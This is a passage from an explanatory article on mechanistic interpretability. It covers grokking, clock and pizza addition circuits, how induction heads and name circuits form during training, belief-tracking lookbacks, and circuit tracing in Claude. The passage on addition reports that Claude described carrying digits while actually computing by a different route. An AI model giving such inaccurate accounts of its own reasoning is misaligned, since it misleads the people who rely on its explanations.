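The network soon got every training sum right, but it needed about 10,000 training steps to do well on new ones. To see what was happening in between, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them.

For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised, and removing the five frequencies made little difference. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary loss hardly changed on old or new sums. But removing the frequencies did more and more harm, so the network was coming to rely on rotation for sums it had already memorised. The loss on new sums fell sharply only as the memorised answers faded, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, well after the rotation method had formed.

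Varma and colleagues argued that weight decay favours rotation because rotation needs less weight than memorising to produce high scores. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. The delay disappeared when the networks had enough sums to learn from, and the loss on old and new examples fell together. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes an attempt to skip the memorising phase by restricting the network's structure. Language models train on most passages only a few times, so they may not have this long delay, even if they learn the same sorts of procedures.

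### Clocks, pizzas and the number of algorithms

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying cosines and sines. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call rotation the clock algorithm and describe an alternative, the pizza algorithm. It finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle and uses that midpoint's direction from the center.

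On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 (at 300°) and 3 (at 90°) lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for each answer becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p} .$$

The new factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes some sums harder than others. The distance is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, which has the same answer. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are both at the centre of the clock, so neither has a direction, even though the sums have different answers, 10 and 12.

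Zhong and colleagues compared two versions of a one-layer transformer on a 59-number clock. In one, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. When they kept only one of this network's circles at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula only about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle can be close together on another. With ordinary attention, the scores for right answers lacked the pizza's strong dependence on the distance between the two numbers, which fits the clock better.

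The researchers then trained networks with attention between these extremes. As attention got stronger, the learned algorithm switched abruptly from pizza to clock, and in wider networks the switch required stronger attention. All the networks learned the same addition rule, so the task alone didn't determine the algorithm. Different random starting weights could also change which algorithm a network learned.

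Many networks used neither algorithm. By Zhong and colleagues' strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain those algorithms. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular layout a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. How often it appears evidently depends on the kind of network and how strict the test is.

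A familiar method can also be hard to recognise when a network lays it out in an unfamiliar way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained to multiply on a clock turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 numbers, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so the network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5 on that clock. The networks had seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies until the paper analysed them in terms suited to multiplication.

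Two later studies dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from Zhong and colleagues, and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons instead of the final scores. In both networks, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency lay on an almost flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern with fixed and ordinary attention. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Architecture still mattered, because networks that received the two numbers side by side, with no attention layer, learned a doughnut-shaped arrangement. The researchers regard the disc as a flattened version of this doughnut.

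*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, each frequency similarly gives some answers higher scores than others, and only the right answer scores well on all of them. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. McCracken and colleagues compare clock and pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

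So the number of algorithms we count depends on how detailed our descriptions are. The task seems to lead networks to the same general method, in which several repeating patterns together identify the answer, while the architecture affects how a network carries it out. Similarly, two language models could both exclude the repeated name, one using its position and the other using the name itself.

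### A model that writes programs for a robot

Unlike clock sums, discourse has a hidden situation to keep track of. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token of text about a simulated robot. The robot operates on an 8-by-8 grid and obeys five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text shows five grids before and after a program runs, followed by the program, but never shows the grids between commands.

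The model learned to write programs that produced the required changes for 92.4% of 10,000 new specifications. For the first half of training, it often repeated itself, and only about 10% of its programs were correct. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, accuracy rose above 90%.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read from the model's internal values, after each command, which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting position and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes got better as the model's programs improved. But the model might have stored only the starting grids and the commands so far, in which case the probes would be computing the robot's state from them.

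The researchers changed the meanings of the commands to separate what the model had represented from what a probe had learned. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the same internal values. If those values held only a list of commands, a new probe should be able to interpret the list under the new meanings too. One set of new meanings swapped left and right. The other changed every command, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move". The table shows the probes' combined accuracy on the three facts, in per cent.

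| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | Every command changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings were easier to read in every case, which supports Jin and Rinard's conclusion that the model represents some of the robot's state. How much it represents is harder to judge. The larger drops may partly reflect a harder problem, since four of the five commands turn the robot under the completely changed meanings, and only two do normally. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison in this respect because it mostly mirrors the robot's path, and the drop there is 1.7 to 5.9 points. But the drop would also be small if the probe read the true state and mirrored it, so this test can't measure how much the model represents. The two-layer probe reached 76.1% under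 meanings the model never encountered, which shows how much a capable probe can compute without relying on the model to represent those meanings.

The researchers also report weaker evidence that the model represents states it hasn't reached yet. The best probe predicted the state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. For one command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

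These experiments show that next-token training can give a model information about a situation that the text never describes step by step. They don't show that the model uses the robot's state to pick the next command, because they changed the probes' task and not the model's internal values. Researchers know every intermediate state in the robot's simple world, but they seldom do in a conversation.

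### Learned networks and hand-built ones

If researchers understand a learned procedure, they should be able to build it themselves. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-built and learned versions on artificial curves of various sizes and angles. The hand-built neurons responded much as the learned ones did, but handled colours and textures less well.

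The hand-built version contained only what its builder had understood. The learned circuit also had many small weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues could not identify, some of which may help with ordinary photographs. On modular addition, the parts outside the main algorithm were less useful. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of their network's 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas, the loss rose by just 3%. When they kept only the parts of the MLP's output that the rotation method needs, the loss fell by 77%.

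Many separate training runs on modular addition give researchers evidence of how readily training finds a procedure, which a hand-built copy can't provide. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes circular patterns in a different kind of system, an image generator that learned to add numbers in pictures using the same trigonometric rules.

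### From one clean task to web text

Modular addition follows an exact rule, and a network trained only on that task can devote all its weights to it. Neural network theorist Mikhail Belkin told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do. When a network is trained on web text, the evidence for any one rule is scattered among millions of unrelated passages, and the network may be able to reuse parts it learned for other tasks.

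The name task shows why the mix of training examples matters. In Adhikari's strings, the last name and the repeated name are always the same, so training doesn't favor a rule that tells them apart. Web text contains sentences where they differ, but the small models can't show whether such sentences are common enough for a language model to learn the better rule, or when in training it would.

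## Training histories: how the name circuit and others form

Most parts of the circuit that chooses between two names are useless on their own. A mark on the second "John" has no effect until another head reads it, and a head that copies names is as likely to copy "John" as "Mary" until something steers it. Gradient descent only follows the slope of the current loss, so it can't build a part for later use.

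To find out how such a circuit forms, researchers examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2 small, so most of this work uses the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained each model on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps and released 154 checkpoints of it.

### How an induction head gets started

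An induction head depends on only one other component, a previous token head earlier in the network. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In language models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly and early in training, and the loss curve showed a bump at the same time. In the same short period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. An architectural change that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when this improvement happened. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads were responsible was mostly correlational.

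*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how the parts get started. It describes a simplified two-layer transformer in which three adjustable strengths make up the induction head. One makes the first head attend to the previous token, another matches the current token with its earlier copies, and the third turns the result into a prediction.

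If the three strengths multiply, each one's slope depends on the other two, so three equal strengths $s$ grow at a rate of $s^2$. Starting from 0.01, they take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 9 more to reach 1. The head has almost no visible effect for most of that time, then seems to appear suddenly. Gradient descent doesn't need foresight to build it, because random starting weights give each part a little strength, which gives the other parts a slope. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in another small model, the head formed just as well or slightly faster when only three such strengths could change, so nothing else had to change for it to form there.

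The training text and the way developers divide it up also matter. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of tokens a model reads before its induction heads begin to form is roughly

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38} ,$$

where $B$ is the number of passages in each training step and $C$ is the number of tokens in each passage. By this formula, doubling $B$ means that the heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more text. The model's size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers also selected training passages by whether any pair of neighbouring tokens occurred in them more than once. With fewer such passages the heads grew more slowly, and when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, none formed.

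### A memorised answer weakens the slope

A model can often predict the same word more simply than with an induction head. In computer science books, "Alan" is commonly followed by "Turing", but a particular book might be about an Alan Baker. A model can store "Turing" in its weights as the usual answer, or it can use an induction head to repeat the surname that followed "Alan" earlier in the book. In Musat and colleagues' experiments, the stored answer formed first. Where that answer is right, the loss and its slopes are then close to zero, so those examples no longer strengthen the induction head.

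They prove how large this effect is in an idealised transformer. Let $f_r$ be the share of predictions that involve tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining predictions in which the text departs from the usual pairing. Once the model is confident in its stored answers, the average gradient towards the induction head shrinks to about $f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$ of its former size. For two invented mixtures of text, this gives:

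$$\begin{aligned} f_r = 0.10,\; f_v = 0.05: &\quad 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145 \\ f_r = 0.50,\; f_v = 0.20: &\quad 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.60 \end{aligned}$$

In the first mixture, only about a seventh of the original gradient remains, so the induction head forms later. The gradient vanishes only if no tokens are rare and the usual pairing is always right. A second theorem shows that, in long contexts, the gradient grows in proportion to how often the relevant pair occurs, which fits Aoyama and colleagues' result about repeated pairs.

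The proofs assume synthetic sequences and a simplified architecture, so we can't use the formula to predict what happens on web text. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* also found evidence that a simpler solution delays a better one. Its transformers first predicted from how often each token had appeared in the context, then quickly switched to using pairs of tokens.

Whole language models also move from simple patterns to more complicated ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints, including some from non-transformer models. The models' predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. These frequencies, together with the similarity in meaning between a word and its context, explained up to 98% of the variation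 in the probabilities that models gave to words in ordinary sentences. A circuit for choosing between names therefore has little effect on averages over ordinary text, and it can get worse without a noticeable change in the loss.

### Worse at names, better at text

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a period of training in which that happens. They gave Pythia checkpoints sentences like the one about Mary and John and compared the scores of the two names, so random guessing would be right half the time. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later rose to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had similar low points, at 29.3% and 36.3%.

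During the dip, the model's preference between the two names switches to the wrong one, but it would rarely have written either. At step 2,000, the average probability was 2.4% for the repeated name, which is wrong, and 1.2% for the right name. Some other token was the most probable on 98.67% of the prompts.

The dip also appears in other training runs. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine further runs of the 160-million-parameter model, with different random seeds, orders of the training text or starting weights. All nine fell below 50%, with low points between 14.7% and 36.3%. The dip also occurred with new names and new templates. On 34 sentences they wrote by hand with varied wording, the original model at step 2,000 chose the right name only once.

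### Showing that the early heads copy names

In Dahiya and Blondin's explanation, heads that copy names develop before anything that suppresses the repeated name. Copying alone would tend to favour John, because John appears twice and Mary once.

To test this, they first looked for harmful heads at the low point by replacing the output of each head in turn. They kept those whose replacement raised the right name's logit relative to both the repeated name and an unrelated third one. In the 160-million-parameter model, this left 21 of the 144 heads. On new sentences, they then replaced the outputs of all 21 with their averages over many sentences in which no name was repeated, because output from a single sentence might have introduced a competing name. The logit difference rose by 0.80 in this model, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger ones.

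Heads could do this harm without copying names, so the next test changed only what the selected heads copied from the first "John". The researchers left the sentence unchanged but gave the heads the values they would have copied if the other name had been there. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score for the repeated name fell by 2.03 and the score for the other name rose by 2.26. The heads' effect followed the name whose values they received, as expected if they copy names.

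Two other tests count against simpler explanations:

- The model might detect that a name is repeated and give it an extra boost. Two mentions together should then raise the name's score by more than the sum of what each mention does alone, but they raised it by less.
- A direction in the model's internal values at the second "John" did encode whether the name had appeared before. If this signal caused the mistake, removing it should help. Removing it made accuracy worse, down to 23.0% at the strongest setting.

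The evidence for choosing these particular heads is stronger in some models than in others. Dahiya and Blondin compared the 21 heads with 200 sets of other heads, matched for layer, attention to the names and several other properties. Replacing the 21 heads raised the logit difference by 1.09 on these sentences, while replacing any of the matched sets raised it by at most 0.06. In a separately trained model of the same size, however, the selected heads scored 0.319 and the best matched set scored 0.316.

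### A finished head in an unfinished model

In the finished 160-million-parameter model, head 8.9 contributes more than any other head to the preference for the right name. It gives 93% of its attention to the second "John" and lowers that name's score directly, whereas GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads work through other heads. Head 8.9 gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% by step 3,000, as accuracy was recovering.

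Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's finished weights into the model at its low point and changed nothing else. They did the same with the corresponding heads in the two larger models. The last column gives the share of the improvement between the low point and the end of training that this change produced.

| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the finished head | At the end of training | Accuracy with the finished head | Share recovered |
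|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 68.7% | 35% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 89.3% | 68% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 81.0% | 41% |

Copying in the finished weights of eight randomly chosen heads recovered between −5% and 11%, so adding mature parts does not help in general. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen in the 160-million-parameter model raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the early head was not simply a weaker version of the finished one. Part of the remaining gap comes from heads that make the right name more likely. Adding eight of those in the 410-million-parameter model brought the recovery to 88%.

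The transplanted head works on values that the early model computes, so by the low point those values must already have contained enough information to pick out the repeated name in most sentences. The model lacked a head that used the information well. This makes the assembly of a many-part circuit less mysterious, since gradient descent can add a head that uses information the model already has.

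### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops before suppression. They suggest, among other explanations, that suppression may become useful only once the model gives the repeated name a substantial probability. This is plausible because the slope that lowers a wrong name's score equals that name's probability, and the repeated name's 2.4% is more than a thousand times its probability in an untrained model. To test this, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes too.

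They also suggest that the mix of training text may determine the order. They trained small networks on a toy task in which the right answer was usually the last symbol of a sequence. In a few sequences, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten networks dipped below chance on these exceptions before learning them, so a common rule and a rarer exception are enough to produce a dip.

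In another experiment, the researchers trained small language models on encyclopedia text and replaced some passages with name sentences. Without name sentences, the model never learned the task. With 5% or 15% name sentences, its accuracy dipped below 50% and then reached about 90% on names it had not seen in those sentences. With 30%, accuracy never dipped, but it ended at only 75.7% on unseen names, even though the model got every familiar name right. The dip is therefore avoidable, though the model that avoided it here learned a less general rule.

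Two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained independently showed the same order, but a different head became the main suppressor in each. One of McDougall and colleagues' explanations for the heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right answer is that they form to correct cruder copying. The order fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the heads reduced overconfidence in general, because there would be little overconfidence to reduce before copying began.

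### The same steps, different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already followed the name circuit through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of the models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion. This supports the guess that, at least in Pythia, the name circuit uses induction heads because they already existed.

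After the circuit had formed, some of its heads changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 started acting as a name mover at around 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at around 30 billion, while other heads maintained the model's performance. Head 4.6 is also one of the 21 heads that Dahiya and Blondin found favouring the repeated name at step 2,000, about 4.2 billion tokens into training. The same copying can evidently hurt at one stage and help at another, depending on what the rest of the model does. Dahiya and Blondin also found that the copying heads as a group later became helpful in this model.

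Tigges and colleagues used path patching to check whether the procedure changed along with the heads. At each checkpoint they measured the share of the effect that passed through each link in the chain, from the heads that detect repetition to the S-inhibition heads, then to the heads that write the answer. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final link, and did not shift dramatically during training. Larger models mostly used the same steps too. The algorithm therefore seems to stay the same even when different heads carry it out. However, the researchers looked for roles already known from GPT-2 small, and the rest of the effect could have passed through other routes that did change.

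They also write that performance generally doesn't fall once a model has begun to learn a task. Dahiya and Blondin's dip comes before the model develops a preference for the right name, so both results can be true. Measurements that start only after the circuit has formed will miss the earlier period when part of it made performance worse.

### An agreement circuit that moves

Subject–verb agreement shows how much can change after a model has learned a task. The next word should be "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and in ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter one. At step 512 the models nearly always favoured the singular verb. By step 2,000 the larger model got 99.0% of such pairs right, but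 at the end of training it got 94.8%.

The heads in the circuit changed during training. At first, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the position just before the verb. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so, with 15.2 as a weaker second route. Many of the neurons that detect or use the subject's number stayed in the circuit and gradually switched routes. None of the eleven models ended training with the same three leading heads it had at step 2,000.

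The circuits also tended to shrink, with fewer neurons at the subject accounting for the same share of the behaviour. Yao and colleagues extracted a circuit of 18 neurons and head 13.7 from the finished 1-billion-parameter model. Giving these components the values they would have had with a plural subject shifted the verb prediction 83% as far as changing the subject itself would have. Doing the same to the whole pathway they came from, which has about 6,000 times as many neurons, shifted it 88% as far.

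The reversal in the name task doesn't happen in every task. In the agreement task, when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal values at the distracting noun, such as "cabinet", the effect was small and in the same direction throughout training.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, spread-out circuit serves as a scaffold for the later, smaller one, but they have not tested whether head 13.7 would have taken over without it. Researchers can't test this from the finished weights, which contain the 18 neurons and the head but no record of what the model used at step 2,000. They would need a new training run with heads 15.7 and 15.2 disabled from the start.

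## Interventions in larger models: pointers, arithmetic and rules of thumb

The name circuit could be specific to GPT-2 small, or to sentences in which one person gives another a drink. To test this, researchers have run similar experiments on models up to 3,000 times the size of GPT-2 small, with tasks that include arithmetic, line breaks and stories about who knows what. In the story experiments, they found a procedure much like the name circuit. On arithmetic, two groups studied nearly the same models and disagreed about whether the models use an algorithm at all.

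### Bob, Carla and the cup of coffee

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote short stories about two characters who each do something the other may not see. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains, because she didn't see Bob fill it. The researchers studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

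The question comes after the story, so when the model reads "coffee", nothing yet shows which drink it will have to name. Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels the people and things by order of appearance and later uses the labels to find the right drink, which they call a lookback. One copy of a label, the address, stays with the stored information, and another copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that information. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. If they match, the head copies over the payload, which is the information stored beside the address.

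For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps are:

1. The model labels Bob and the bottle "first", and Carla and the cup "second". In layers 20 to 34, these labels are at the characters' and containers' own tokens.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which it also labels as the second drink. All three labels are there by layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the final token as pointers.
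4. The pointers match the addresses at "coffee", and attention brings back the label "second drink".
5. That label now serves as a pointer. It stays at the final token from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56 it leads attention to "coffee" again, this time to fetch the word itself.

A simpler model could copy "coffee" straight to the end without any labels. To rule this out, the researchers wrote a second story with new drinks and the order reversed. Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with, say, water. The right answer is now "tea". They took the final token's vector from the run on this story and inserted it into the run on the original.

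If the vector contains the word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. Without patching, the model doesn't answer "beer" in either run, and the second story doesn't mention it. Patching at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The final token therefore holds a pointer in the earlier layers and the word itself in the later ones.

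Two further experiments moved the labels themselves. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the story's sentences, ran the model on this version, and put its vectors for "beer" and "coffee" into the original run. This swapped the words' labels but not the words, so "beer" had the labels that mark Carla and the cup in the original. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer".

In the other, they swapped the labels on the characters and containers. The model copies those labels to both the drinks and the question, so pointers and addresses should change together and still match, leaving the answer as it was. The answer should change only if the drinks keep their old labels. As predicted, the answer flipped only when the researchers held the drink tokens fixed.

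### When one character can see the other

Some of the stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model should then answer "coffee" instead of "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues took values from a story in which Bob can see Carla and inserted them into one in which he can't.

Between layers 10 and 23, patching the sentence about visibility was enough to change the answer. After layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens was enough. In layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. This fits another lookback, with the address in one of these places and the pointer in the other, so that changing only one creates a mismatch. The researchers could not establish what this lookback fetches. Their results, which involve only two characters, suggest it could be a label for the person being watched, but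 don't prove it.

All these experiments used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so they show how it gets those answers, but not how often it succeeds or why it fails. On the name task, Zhang and colleagues found circuits that matched nearly all of GPT-2 small's correct answers but few of its errors. The mechanism here might likewise account for the model's correct answers but few of its errors. However, Prakash and colleagues also found evidence of the mechanism in stories from a separate dataset, BigToM.

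The word "belief" can also suggest too much. Carla believes the cup contains coffee because she put it there, so the model could just as well use the first two lookbacks to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" The visibility experiments come closer to testing the difference between what is true and what a character could know, though they leave open whether this amounts to understanding.

The lookback clearly resembles the name circuit. In both, the model stores a record of where something is separately from the thing itself, and changing the record changes the answer. GPT-2 small uses its record to avoid a name, while the larger models use theirs to retrieve the name of a drink. Nobody designed either system of pointers, and the two systems appear in models of very different sizes from different developers.

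### Tracing steps inside Claude

Prakash and colleagues began with a hypothesis about the steps and tested it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead used a method that suggests the steps. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method, described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, trains a replacement for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of which features raise or lower which others.

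The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers checked their conclusions by suppressing or activating features in Claude itself. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. The examples show that Claude contains certain procedures, but not how typical those procedures are.

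In one example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", and the graph includes features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Like the patch that produced "beer", this shows that a later step uses whatever value an earlier step supplies. But the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so both a two-step procedure and a memorised association contribute to the answer.

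To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two paths at once. One is approximate and combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works as long as the approximate path is off by less than 5.

The last-digit feature is an entry in a small lookup table, like the addition table children learn at school, and Claude also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. For example, it is active in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. Adding 9 and 6 gives a last digit of 5, and Claude predicts 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A lookup table can therefore be part of a procedure that works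 in many settings.

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described adding the digits and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do them in a different way.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to compose the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, since it writes one token at a time.

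When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote towards "habit" instead. They also activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break. The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like" in "like a starving rabbit".

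Next-token training can produce such planning because gradients from the loss on "rabbit" also flow back through attention to the earlier positions it reads from. The model can therefore learn to compute something at those positions that only helps several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planning in the others, or Claude may not always plan.

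### An exact comparison of rough counts

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Astral Codex Ten essay's line-breaking example, shows how closely a model can combine an algorithm with a set of heuristics.

Much of the text Claude learned from has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters so far, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one test passage the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. Claude correctly predicts a line break. The researchers could change that prediction by replacing Claude's internal count with the average value for other counts.

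Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger value on the curve for line width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whether the limit is 40 characters or 140. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Claude combines several heads with different offsets. It predicted line breaks well at every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

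The count used in this comparison is much cruder. In the first layer, each counting head estimates how many tokens have passed since the last line break and multiplies that by about four, the average number of characters in a token. It then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97. So an attention head's rule of thumb can serve as an input to a general algorithm.

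The rule of thumb can also fail in ways that exact counting wouldn't. In files that record changes to computer code, the string "@@" can mark a place to start counting afresh. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose, some counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, which disrupted the prediction. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction badly mostly came from code or were separators of some kind.

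A follow-up on models with public weights, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone did not determine how well it handled line breaks.

### A bag of heuristics

Claude's method for addition has a general structure, but Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models have no coherent algorithm for arithmetic. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, mostly on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B reads any whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it can't easily use the digit-by-digit method people use on paper.

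The researchers used patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic, then examined individual neurons in the MLPs of its later layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance. Many followed simple rules, such as responding when the first number was even or when a number fell in a certain range. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, counting a match when the overlap exceeded 60%.

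A neuron can follow a recognisable pattern without contributing to the answer, so the researchers also switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which that rule applied, and fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

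On average, the sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than the sums it got right, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if it failed because it had too few rules for them. When the model was wrong, those neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less, partly because some didn't respond to every sum their rule covers.

In Pythia-6.9B, the same kinds of neurons were already responsible for most correct answers at step 23,000 of training, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. The final set of neurons then formed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these neurons replaced a different mechanism, unlike in grokking, where a general procedure replaces memorised answers.

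### Addition on several circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, but reached a very different conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models represent each number as a helix, which combines the number's size with its positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models then add by rotation, like the networks trained on clock sums.

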